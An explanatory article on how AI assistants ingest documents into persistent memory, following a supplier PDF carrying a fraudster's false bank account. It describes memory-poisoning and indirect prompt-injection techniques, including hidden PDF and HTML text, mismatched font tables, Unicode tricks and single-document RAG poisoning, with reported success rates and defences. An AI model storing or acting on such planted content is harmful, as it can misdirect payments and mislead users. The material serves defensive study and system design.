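# Document ingestion into an AI system's memory: how external content becomes stored entries, and the risks that follow

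## What it means for a document to enter memory

In an AI assistant with persistent memory, document ingestion is the process of receiving a document, such as a file, web page or email, and storing content from it for the assistant to consult in later sessions. A user who has shared a contract once can later ask about the notice period without sharing the contract again. Ingestion also gives the document's author, who may be a stranger, some influence over the assistant's answers weeks later, when the document itself is no longer at hand. The practice is already common. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can draw on, depending on plan and region.

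### Models, sessions and stores

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and a conversation does not change them. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its context window, the limited stretch of input it can process at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and any attached document all take up space in it. A session is one continuous conversation or task, and the window empties when it ends. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, opening files or sending email.

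Persistent memory is the information an AI system keeps between sessions and consults later. The memory store is the database or set of files that holds it, and a memory entry is one item in the store, often a sentence in the model's own words. A larger context window does not replace persistent memory. It improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next one by themselves, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*.

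The memory writer is the component that carries content into the store. In some products it is the assistant itself, which calls a memory tool during a conversation, and in others it is a separate memory manager that reads the exchange and picks out what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels into the store: an explicit instruction to remember, a standing policy in the system prompt, compaction (replacing a long history with a summary when the window fills or the session ends), and turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

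### A supplier's PDF

The running example is a company's assistant that works for a clerk who pays suppliers. The clerk uploads a 12-page PDF from one supplier and asks for a summary of the delivery terms. Those terms are true, but a fraudster has got a false line into the PDF, which states that payments to the supplier now go to a new account. That account belongs to the fraudster. The memory store already holds an entry with the supplier's genuine account. The assistant writes its summary and the session ends. Three weeks later, the clerk opens a new session, without the PDF, and asks the assistant to prepare the payment of an invoice.

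Untrusted content is text written by someone other than the user or the operator of the system. The whole PDF is untrusted, including its true terms, even though the clerk uploaded it.

### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences, policies, or a supplier's delivery times. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out, such as a shipment that got stuck last spring because a customs form was missing. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent can load and follow when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as a more damaging target than facts, because a procedure directs the agent's actions rather than just informing them. The fraudulent account number could be stored as a fact, where other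 stored facts might contradict it, or as a step in a procedure for paying this supplier, where there might be no such check.

Other authors classify memory differently, and the labels can mislead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in their large survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, distinguish factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory is the material of the current task. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes another common scheme, CoALA, which uses the psychologist Endel Tulving's terms. Semantic memory corresponds roughly to facts, episodic memory to experiences, and procedural memory keeps its name.

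Some designs build assumptions about reliability into these categories. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) presents a memory system for organisations that classes whatever it reads directly from chats, files and other sources as factual, and treats it as true unless the source changes. This rule is sensible for a price list that someone edits every month, but it would not catch the error in the clerk's PDF, which was wrong when it arrived and will never change.

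### Copies and entries

A system can store a document's exact words or a shorter statement composed from them. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software cuts the document into passages, stores them verbatim in a searchable index, and places the best-matching passages in the context window when a question comes in. A memory writer instead reads the document and composes the shorter statement. The research system *Mem-T* (2026) gives its model a tool for writing concise, standalone declarative statements, and the tool's instructions list knowledge from documents among the things to extract. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory manager that does the same with conversations, extracting the salient points and consolidating them. This compression is deliberate, and OpenAI acknowledges that it means memory does not retain every detail.

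When a document becomes a memory entry, the information lost may matter more than the information kept. A RAG system would return the false line to the clerk as a passage from a particular PDF, with the surrounding text. A memory entry might contain only "The supplier's bank account is 4471," with no sign that this came from an attachment or that the clerk had asked about deliveries, not payments. To preserve such details, a system must deliberately record provenance, meaning where an entry came from and what it was derived from. Laundering occurs when an entry's untrusted origin is lost through rewriting, repetition or passage through a trusted tool.

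Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. Lin and colleagues report a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers examined the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on it less. The claim came from a user, but a memory writer that makes a user's tentative remark sound more certain could presumably do the same to a supplier's.

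Copies are still not safe, because the index also contains the false line and a question about payment will retrieve it. Hu and colleagues describe the boundary as historically lying between static collections that someone else maintains and a store that grows out of the agent's own activity, but they concede that newer systems blur it because both kinds share much of the same machinery.

### Embeddings and similarity search

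The most important shared part is the search. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes for a piece of text in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. To find relevant entries, the system computes an embedding for the new request and compares it with the embedding of every entry. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

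cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction).

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the clerk's question about the supplier's account has the vector (3, 4), the entry with the genuine account has (4, 3), and an entry about delivery times has (12, −5). The vectors' lengths are 5, 5 and 13. The account entry scores (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The delivery entry scores (3×12 − 4×5) / (5×13) = 16/65, or about 0.25. The system ranks the entries by score and puts the top few into the context window, so it includes the account entry and probably leaves out the delivery entry.

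The fraudulent entry, with slightly different wording and the vector (5, 4), scores 31/32.02, about 0.97, and moves ahead of the genuine one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts are related, not whether either is true or who wrote it, so two contradictory statements about the same account will both score high. Not every system searches this way. Lin and colleagues also list keyword matching, graphs of linked entries and combinations of these, and some agents load certain files whole at the start of every session.

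### Write, retrieve, generate

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce the whole process to two lines:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M | the memory store before the session | includes the genuine account |
| U = (q, d) | the user's input: a query q and a document d | the request for a summary, with the PDF |
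| W | the memory writer | produces new entries from the PDF and the conversation |
| M' | the store after the session | the old entries plus the new ones |
| U' | the input in a later session | the request to prepare a payment |
| R | the retrieval mechanism | selects entries that bear on the payment |
| G | the model that generates the response | receives the request and the selected entries |
| y | the response | the payment instruction with an account number |

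The first line describes the session in which the clerk uploads the PDF. The sign ∪ means union, so the new store contains everything in the old one plus whatever the writer adds. M appears inside W because a writer may consider existing entries, for instance to avoid duplicates. The second line describes the later session. It does not include the document d, so anything in the PDF that affects the payment has to pass through M'.

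The formula is a simplification because union only adds entries, whereas real systems also merge, overwrite and delete them. Hu and colleagues place these operations in a separate step, which they call evolution, between the formation of new entries and their retrieval. In the example, a store that only grows would keep both the genuine account and the fraudulent one, but a store that resolves conflicts may keep only one of them.

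### Injection and poisoning

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in content that the model will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into the store so that it affects later sessions. An attacker can use an injection to poison memory, but many injections aim only at the current session. Poisoning also doesn't require an instruction, since a plausible false statement may be enough. Dash and colleagues stress that the two also differ in effort, because the text of an ordinary injection has to be in the context window each time it is to work, while a poisoner needs only one successful write.

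Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, compare this to cross-site scripting, a web attack in which a site passes an attacker's script to a visitor's browser, which runs it. An ordinary indirect injection resembles reflected cross-site scripting, in which the script travels inside a single request, perhaps in a doctored link, and the site sends it straight back. An injection into memory resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which the script sits in the site's database, inside a comment for example, and reaches everyone who opens the page afterwards.

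The comparison works well for timing but less well for remedies. A web developer can encode stored text so that browsers display it instead of running it. Dash and colleagues note that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural division between instructions and data. The line in the clerk's PDF is simply false, and it need not contain any command that a filter could catch.

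### What the attacker can and cannot do

The main threat model assumes an attacker with little access. In Pulipaka and colleagues' version, the attacker controls only the document d. They cannot access the model, the system prompt, the memory writer or the retrieval mechanism, view the store, or take part in the later session. Dash and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who cannot pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, though theirs may read public documentation. The attacker must therefore guess what the user will ask in a later session, possibly weeks after writing the document. Even so, Pulipaka and colleagues got planted content into memory in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts on one model.

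For an attack through memory to work, the attacker's content must be stored, a later session must recall it, and the assistant must act on it. Researchers measure each step separately. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content enters the store. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions that recall the planted entry, and the use rate is the share of those sessions in which the assistant's behaviour follows it. If each rate counts only cases that passed the previous step, multiplying the three gives the chance that an attack succeeds from end to end. Hypothetical rates of 80, 50 and 50 per cent, for example, give 20 per cent. The overall chance can therefore be low even when the use rate is high. Dash and colleagues use another measure, the later-effect rate, which is the share of stored malicious entries that change behaviour in a follow-up session. It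 combines recall and use, so it is not directly comparable with a use rate.

Some studies assume a stronger attacker. Gadgil and colleagues start with the harmful text already in the agent's memory files and leave open how it got there, so their main experiments test what happens after the text is stored, not how often an attacker succeeds in storing it.

### From 2023 to 2026

The danger is as old as the feature. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues gave a test application built on the model GPT-4 a simple long-term store. An injection led the model to save part of the attack there. The researchers reset the session, and the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, at which point the attack took hold again. (Its only effect was a pirate accent.)

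In October 2023, *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues) borrowed a design from operating systems. It treated the context window as a computer's main memory and an external store as its disk, and gave the model functions to move text between them. Context windows were small then. The standard GPT-4 held about 8,000 tokens, or some 140 short messages. GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1 per cent of questions about earlier conversations when working from a summary, and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT.

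Companies soon added memory to their products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post of June 2026, dates ChatGPT's saved memories to April 2024 and a background process that curates memories from past chats to April 2025. It also announces a new architecture for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's assistant Claude gained recall of past conversations in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. NDTV's *Anthropic Tries To Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* reports that Anthropic extended memory to free users in March 2026. By August 2026, memory was on by default for individual plans, and chat shared it with Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

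## Turning a file into text the model will read

When the clerk uploads the supplier's PDF, a parser converts it into text for the model to read. Parsers are also called extractors or, in RAG systems, document loaders. The clerk sees the PDF's pages, but most products never show the clerk the parser's output. If the output differs from the pages, the memory writer works from text that nobody has looked at.

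### What the formats contain

A PDF is largely a list of instructions that place character codes at coordinates on the page, and a font supplies the shapes to draw. A parser has to turn the codes back into letters separately. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes how it does this. The parser first checks the font's ToUnicode table, which assigns a letter to each code. If there is no table, it infers letters from the font's encoding and the names of its shapes, and if those are missing too, it takes the raw code as the letter. The PDF standard doesn't require the ToUnicode table to agree with the shapes. In one of Liu and Ming's constructions, the page shows an R and the extracted text has an A. The standard also doesn't require the instructions to follow reading order, so a parser that goes through the file from start to finish may read down the columns of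 a table that a person would read across.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of small XML files, which label content with tags. Body text, footers, comments, speaker notes and formatting rules can be stored in different parts of the archive. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) divides the parser's job into three decisions: which parts to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and what order to write out content that is arranged in two dimensions on the page.

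A web page is HTML, which is text with tags, plus style rules that tell the browser what to show. A simple parser strips the tags and keeps the words, including any that the style rules hide. Some pages load their text by script, and a parser that does not run scripts gets an almost empty page. Emails often carry the same message twice, once as plain text and once as HTML, and the two versions need not match. The recipient's mail program may show one while the parser reads the other. Replies usually include the earlier messages in the same body, so a parser that flattens the thread can lose track of who wrote which sentence. A scanned letter is a picture and has no text until software recognises the characters.

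### Text layer or picture of the page

Software can either read the characters stored in a file, called its text layer, or render the page as an image and recover the words from that. Optical character recognition (OCR) recovers them character by character. A vision model, which is a language model that also accepts images, reads the page more as a person would.

| Method | Works from | What it can miss or get wrong |
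|---|---|---|
| Text layer | characters stored in the file | words inside pictures, layout, whether a person can see the text |
| Rendering and OCR | the image of the page | faint or tiny print, similar characters, table structure, link addresses |
| Rendering and a vision model | the image of the page | the same details, with the added risk of a fluent guess |

For the clerk, OCR errors matter most in the account number, because a dictionary can correct a misread word but a misread digit just produces another number. Rendering also leaves out material a user may want, such as speaker notes or the formula behind a spreadsheet total. It still protects better against hidden text, because words that aren't visible on the page don't appear in the image.

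Cost favors text extraction. Li puts it at roughly a hundredth of the price of rendering a document and reading it with a vision model, and the difference grows with each page. Liu and Ming found signs that the web version of Gemini 3, Google's assistant, switches methods on long files. They submitted PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between page and text. None of the 25 got through in one-page files, or when harmless filler brought the length to 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did at 120 pages. Gemini didn't notify the user of any change. It would probably have read the clerk's 12 pages as images, but it might have used the text layer for a long framework contract from the same supplier.

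A filter that deleted all invisible text would leave many scanned files with no text at all, because scanning software often lays invisible OCR text over the picture so that people can search it.

### How page and text come apart

The simplest mismatch is text that the parser extracts but a person cannot see. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the PDF Association, lists several ways to hide text, which are full transparency, a font size of zero, white letters on a white background and placement behind an image. It discusses automated screening of job applications, where applicants can benefit from hidden text that pads out their experience, even if the text gives the screening model no instructions. The benchmark *CrackedPDFs* (2026) includes two other methods, placing text beyond the edge of the page and using very low contrast. It pairs each harmless PDF with a copy that has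 hidden text on every page, so a tester can compare the two.

HTML has more places to hide text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems that read social websites, focuses on those that typically survive ingestion, including off-screen text, alt text (image descriptions for people who cannot see the image) and ARIA labels, which screen readers use. Document metadata, such as a title or keyword field, can also carry a claim if the parser includes it.

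Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, allows further tricks. Zero-width characters take up no space, so a word containing one can look normal but fail to match a keyword filter. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a". Other characters reverse the direction of the text that follows, so its order on the screen differs from its order in the file.

Some mismatches involve no hidden text. With a false ToUnicode table, the clerk's PDF could show the supplier's genuine account on the page while the parser extracts 4471. Li shows that parsers can also omit visible text from Office files. For example, if a pump manual states the maximum safe pressure in its footer and the parser reads only the body, the model's summary will leave out the limit.

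Li ran ten common extractors on files with a unique marker string in each place that can hold text. The extractors returned text from 19 places that a person would not see in the normal view, and at least one extractor missed each of 12 visible places. PowerPoint extractors mostly included hidden text, while Word extractors mostly omitted visible text. Two of the Word extractors, python-docx and unstructured, left out headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

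Hidden content is a poor sign of bad intent, though. In a sample of 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources, Li found speaker notes in 71 per cent of presentations, footers in 56 per cent of Word documents and hidden text in 7 per cent. A filter that rejected files with any of these features would reject many of a company's ordinary files.

### How often the mismatch reaches the model

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular document loaders against 19 automated attack techniques using Word, HTML and PDF files. Some techniques inserted content that a reader would not notice, and others garbled what the loader extracts from visible text. The attacks succeeded in 74.4 per cent of 357 scenarios. The researchers then confirmed the threat on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. The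 74.4 per cent figure covers only the loading stage and the techniques the researchers chose. It does not measure how often systems give false answers or how many real documents are dangerous.

Liu and Ming built PDFs around their 25 mismatches, submitted them to seven commercial services through the services' APIs in March 2026, and asked ordinary questions. Each service let through between 12 and 21 of the 25. A mismatch counted if it worked at least once in ten calls, though most of those that counted worked at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents without the manipulation, no model gave the false answer.

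In October 2026 Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five misleading Office files, ten times each. The files contained no instructions to the model. In 64 per cent of the 400 trials, the attack succeeded, meaning that the answer adopted the false reading without flagging a discrepancy. How the file reached the model mattered more than which model read it. Anthropic's chat assistant Claude gave the false reading in 80 per cent of trials, and its coding agent Claude Code did so in 24 per cent. The agents that did well unpacked each file's archive and looked at its parts, while those that did badly relied on standard extraction.

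Li then bypassed the products and gave three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, only the extracted text. They gave the false answer every time, and the right one every time when the text came from a clean file. One test spreadsheet stored a total of 1,000,000 but displayed it as $1,000, using a format that divides by a thousand. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the stored total against the line items, found that they added up, and accepted it. The line items were unscaled too, so the check could not have exposed the problem. This kind of mismatch is not always an error, since in an honest budget headed "in thousands" the stored figure would be the right one. Li used only a few documents per attack, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that a capable model cannot recover a page it never received.

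### Hidden text on web pages

An agent that browses the web ingests pages itself. It requests a page, and a fetching tool returns the source or a stripped version into the context window. *Agent Attacks via Memory Injection* (Raghav and Choong, 2026), a submission to an Apart Research sprint, studied this route into memory. Pulipaka and colleagues, including Raghav, describe it as a study of web agents that fetch pages with instructions hidden in the HTML.

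TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells a hypothetical case from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a page contains no instruction, only a recommendation to use a certain travel support firm for urgent changes. The extractor passes the text on as ordinary prose, and the assistant stores it as a fact about how the organisation handles travel. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm.

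In tests, hidden text can succeed much less often on web pages than in uploaded files. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested pages that promoted a product only in hidden elements. With Gemini-3-Flash and no defence, hidden factual claims succeeded in 18.2 per cent of cases and hidden instructions in 2.3 per cent. A defensive prompt reduced both rates to zero, and two other models had rates of zero without any defence. A search agent typically reads several pages, and its tools may discard hidden elements, so these figures do not apply to an assistant that reads one uploaded file in full.

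People place such text on live sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined injections in page headers, comments, metadata and ordinary elements. To decide what a visitor could see, the researchers loaded each page in a real browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run and inspected the element that held the text. Injections were hidden more often in elements no more than one pixel wide or high than in elements that the style rules switch off. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that on the code-sharing site GitHub, most agents receive the raw Markdown (a simple notation for formatted text), including comments, while people see the rendered page.

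### Splitting the text into chunks

A single embedding for the clerk's whole PDF would blend deliveries, returns, liability and payment, and would match no question well. This is why RAG systems index passages, or chunks, instead of whole documents. Neighbouring chunks usually overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary survives whole in one of them. For a document of N tokens, a chunk size c and an overlap o, the number of chunks is

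n = ⌈(N − o) / (c − o)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 12 pages come to about 8,000 tokens, and the system uses chunks of 500 tokens with an overlap of 50. A new chunk then starts every 450 tokens, and 7,950 / 450 is about 17.7, which gives 18 chunks. The last one has only 350 tokens.

*Confundo* (2026) points out that splitting can spoil an attack, because a chunk boundary may fall inside the planted text and leave fragments that match the target question less well. The attacker usually does not know the chunk size. Splitting helps mainly against long passages. With the settings above, a 300-token passage fits whole into one chunk from 201 of every 450 starting positions, or about 45 per cent of the time. A 20-token line, which is all the fraudster needs, always fits whole because it is shorter than the overlap.

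Splitting a file into chunks can separate a statement from its context. Suppose page 9 introduces a list with "the supplier says" and the date of the notice, and the line about the new account comes 600 tokens later. No 500-token chunk can hold both, so the index will contain a chunk that gives the account number as fact, with no source or date. Tables lose context in the same way when their column headings end up in another chunk. Cutting at section headings instead of at a fixed length reduces the problem, but long sections still need to be split.

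A system can restore the context a chunk lost in two ways. One is to store metadata beside the text, such as the file name, page, sender and upload date, so the software can filter results by source. The model sees these fields only if the software includes them with the passage. The other is to add a short introduction to each chunk before computing the embedding, such as "From the supplier's delivery terms, page 9, which the clerk uploaded on 3 March. The supplier says:". This also helps the search because the chunk now contains the supplier's name. At 40 tokens each, 18 introductions add 720 tokens to the index.

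The reliability of this added information depends on where it came from. Whoever made the PDF filled in its author and date fields, and a model that writes an introduction from the document can repeat false claims the document contains about itself. The company's own system records the upload time and the account that uploaded the file, so the fraudster cannot set them from inside the PDF.

### A false passage in the search index

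A document can poison a store most simply when the system stores chunks verbatim, because no memory writer has to select the false text. If the parser extracts a false line and the system indexes the file, the write rate is 100 per cent. Studies of this attack usually start with the planted text already in the index. They report how often the model gives the attacker's answer to a chosen question, which depends on both whether the system retrieves the text and whether the model uses it.

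*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first attack of this kind on RAG. It planted five texts for each target question in a database of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 90 per cent of the time. Five texts were enough because a search returns only a few results, and texts written to match the question can take up most of them.

Later researchers doubted that an attacker could plant so many false texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that most earlier attacks needed enough false texts to outnumber the correct ones among the results, and designed an attack that needs only one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, also use one document per question, written as a news update. The update gives the accepted answer, reports invented events that overturned it, and cites supposed authorities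 for the new answer. Across 100 questions from each of three standard datasets and four models, the attack's success rate ranged from 61 to 91 per cent. The rate might be lower with full document collections, because the tests used a sample of each, which left fewer correct passages to compete for a place in the results.

A notice that the supplier has changed banks would suit the fraudster well, because it explains in advance why the new account details differ from the genuine ones in the store. The fraudster would not need to break into anything to plant it. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties among the places where an outsider's text can enter a private index.

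### Checks at this step

The most useful check compares the extracted text with the rendered page, but it is slow to run on every file. In Liu and Ming's test, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic paper, while their scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds. The scanner checks for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the page, such as replacement text or incomplete font tables, without analysing the wording. It flagged hidden text in about 0.5 per cent of 5,000 ordinary web PDFs, but font problems in 6.8 per cent of 4,722 academic papers. A company could scan every file and run the slower comparison only on flagged files and pages with bank details.

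Li's tool Prism reconstructs what a person would see in an Office file, using the format's own display rules, in about half a millisecond. Three models gave the false answer on all 28 additional test files, but on none of them after Prism had processed the files. When used to check existing extractors, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents. The fast version does not cover the contents of PowerPoint slides, so slides still need rendering, and it missed text in a half-point font.

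Standard Unicode normalisation, which merges different encodings of the same character, does not remove zero-width spaces or Cyrillic look-alikes, so invisible characters need a separate rule. Deleting every zero-width character would damage Persian text and some emoji, so it is safer to flag them inside account numbers, web addresses and Latin-script words. *PhantomText Toolkit*, Pajola's code page for the Castagnaro study, offers a scanner for zero-width characters, look-alikes, added accents and changes in text direction.

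A team should also test its own loader on a file with a different marker word in each of the body, footer, comments, notes, alt text and hidden text, then search the output for each word. It should run the test on both a short and a long file, given what happened to Gemini at 120 pages, and repeat it after updates. Liu and Ming found that 21 of their mismatches got through with GPT-5.4 and 18 with GPT-5.5. Reading a few finished chunks without the document at hand will show whether each still identifies its source and date.

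If the fraudster put the false line in ordinary black type on page 9, the extracted text matches the visible page and the file passes all of these checks. Catching the false line requires comparing it with the account already on record or phoning the supplier.

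## Choosing what to remember and merging it with what is stored

After the parser extracts the text of the supplier's PDF, the memory writer has to select what to keep. It also has to handle subjects that already have an entry in the store, such as the supplier's bank account.

### The four write channels

The four channels that Dash and colleagues identify differ in what triggers a write and what decides the content.

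| Channel | Trigger | What decides the content | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | a request to remember something | the instruction itself | the clerk asks the assistant to remember the delivery times |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | any content that arrives during a task | the model's judgement of what fits the policy | the assistant judges that payment details are worth keeping |
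| Compaction | a full context window or the end of a session | the compaction prompt and the model's summary | the summary of the session mentions the account |
| Turning a finished task into a procedure | a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a success | the model's judgement that the steps are reusable | the assistant saves its steps for paying this supplier |

Dash and colleagues say that an explicit instruction leads to a direct write, in which the agent stores what the instruction specifies without further reasoning. The other channels lead to inferred writes, in which the model works out what to store. If the clerk asks the assistant to save its payment steps as a skill, that is still an explicit instruction, even though the result is a procedure.

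Standing policies are often vague. Dash and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose system prompt instructed the model to save relevant or important information without defining either word. A supplier's bank account is relevant to a clerk who pays suppliers, so storing the line on page 9 would comply with such a policy.

Compaction adds to memory only if the summary is kept after the session ends. Developers have not settled on one way to compact. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found seven compaction strategies, although the agents had similar tools for reading, searching, editing and running code.

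Procedures can also change after they are first stored. Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise a skill each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. A payment to the fraudster's account would run without an error, so these agents would treat it as validated.

### The assistant's own tool or a separate manager

An assistant that writes through a memory tool during the conversation can see the clerk's request, so it can take into account that the clerk asked about deliveries. But it also has to decide what to store while it writes the summary, and it may store nothing.

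A separate memory manager works from a record of the conversation, often after the session has ended. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to compare five memory systems. The record in this study contains the user's request, the assistant's messages and tool calls, the tool results, and the final answer. It omits the memory entries that the assistant recalled at the start, because the manager would otherwise store them again after each session.

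How the false line can reach the store depends on what this record includes. If it includes the parser's output, the manager can extract the line directly from the PDF's text. If it includes only the messages between the clerk and the assistant, the line gets in only when the assistant repeats it in its summary. A developer who wants to keep document text out of memory therefore has to consider the assistant's answers as well as the attachments.

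The manager in *Uni-Mem* (2026) has four tools, for searching, creating, updating and deleting entries. The create tool stores one self-contained statement and preserves names, dates and quantities. The update tool replaces an entry's text and embedding but keeps its ID number. The instructions for the update tool limit its use to explicit corrections or replacements of the same fact. A notice that a supplier has changed banks fits that description even if the notice is fake.

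### How Mem0 extracts and merges facts

The system that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025 works in two phases. Extraction starts when a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply. The manager builds a prompt

P = (S, {mₜ₋ₘ, …, mₜ₋₂}, mₜ₋₁, mₜ)

in which S is a summary of the whole conversation, the braces contain a number of recent messages, and the last two items are the new pair. A model reads P and returns a list of candidate facts. It should take them only from the new pair and use the rest to understand it, for instance to work out which supplier "they" refers to. Chhikara and colleagues included ten earlier messages in their experiments, and a background process refreshed the summary from time to time.

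In the update phase, the software searches the store for the entries most similar to each candidate (ten in the experiments). The model receives these entries along with the candidate and picks one of four operations. For example, the genuine entry might be "The supplier's bank account is 8820" and the candidate "The supplier's bank account is 4471".

| Operation | When the model should choose it | Possible result for the clerk |
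|---|---|---|
| ADD | no existing entry has the same meaning | the store contains both accounts |
| UPDATE | the new fact adds to an existing entry | one entry states that the account changed from 8820 to 4471 |
| DELETE | the new fact contradicts an existing entry | the genuine account disappears |
| NOOP | the store needs no change | the false line stays out |

The model chooses by comparing the meaning of the new fact with that of the old ones. It does not have to consider who made either statement, and a contradiction counts against the older entry. This works well when a user has moved house, since the new address is usually correct. In the clerk's case, it could remove the only entry that would have exposed the fraud.

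Merging can also destroy good information when there is no attack. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested several memory designs on the chats and emails of fictional users. In one case, the memory writer had misfiled a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, so the replacement rule, working as intended, overwrote it with a passing cold.

Other systems still use the four operations. The updater in *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building and training memory systems, chooses between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. In April 2026, however, Mem0 replaced its two phases with a single model call that only adds entries, according to the company's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026). The company had found that comparing new facts with existing entries was slow, and that overwriting and deleting sometimes lost details that would have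 been useful later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both locations. The open-source version works the same way.

According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, the redesign cut the median extraction time from about two seconds to one. Accuracy on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5 per cent. Mem0 changed the search at the same time, so the increase does not show how much add-only storage contributed.

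Under the new design, the false line can't erase the clerk's genuine entry, but the search has to rank the two accounts. According to the migration guide, the search favours the most relevant and current information, and the fraudulent account is more recent. Mem0 does not yet handle such conflicts well. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, it scored 35.7 per cent for resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest result in ten categories. The store also keeps growing unless the developer deletes entries or gives them an expiry date. A later feature ranks rarely used entries lower but never removes them.

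The redesign also changed how the system treats the assistant's own statements. The old version often ignored them, so a user who later asked about a flight the assistant had booked might get no answer. The new version stores them with the same weight as the user's. On another benchmark, LongMemEval, accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said in a single session rose from 46.4 to 98.2 per cent. But if the assistant mentions the new account in its summary for the clerk, the extractor can now store the supplier's claim as the assistant's own statement.

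### Linked notes, dated relations and core blocks

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores the original text of each note with a timestamp, generated keywords, tags and a short description of the context, an embedding, and links to other notes. The embedding covers the generated text as well as the original. When a new note arrives, the software finds the nearest existing notes and a model selects which of them to link to it. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code needs two model calls per note, one to write it and one for both linking and rewriting. In the example, the note with account 8820 would keep its text, but a model that treated the PDF as correct could relabel it as the supplier's former account.

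Graphiti, from the company Zep, stores a graph in which entities such as people and companies are points and the relations between them are lines. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes its three levels: the raw messages (called episodes), the entities and facts that a model extracts from them, and summaries of related groups. Each relation has four timestamps. Two record when the fact became true and stopped being true in the world, and two record when the system added and retired the relation. The timestamps let Graphiti answer where a user lived in February even after the user has moved, an example given in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. When facts conflict, Graphiti marks the old relation as no longer valid instead of overwriting it.

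Suppose the PDF gives 1 March as the date of the change and the clerk uploads it on 3 March. If Graphiti's model recognises the conflict, the system marks the supplier's relation with account 8820 as ending on 1 March and retires it on 3 March. It marks the relation with account 4471 as starting on 1 March and records it on 3 March. An auditor could reconstruct this history later, but the clerk's question about the current account would still lead to 4471, because the date of the change comes from the false notice. The episode keeps the original sentence, but *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) points out that a search returns the rewritten facts and not the raw text.

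Letta grew out of MemGPT and keeps its division between a small working area and a larger archive. Letta's core memory is always in the context window, so the assistant can use it without searching. This suits facts that matter in almost every task, such as the clerk's role and the currency the company uses. Space in the core is limited, so the writer has to choose what to put there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the entries already in memory may influence which new ones are added and how the writer summarises them. A false account number in the core would be in the model's context during every task, including those unrelated to the supplier.

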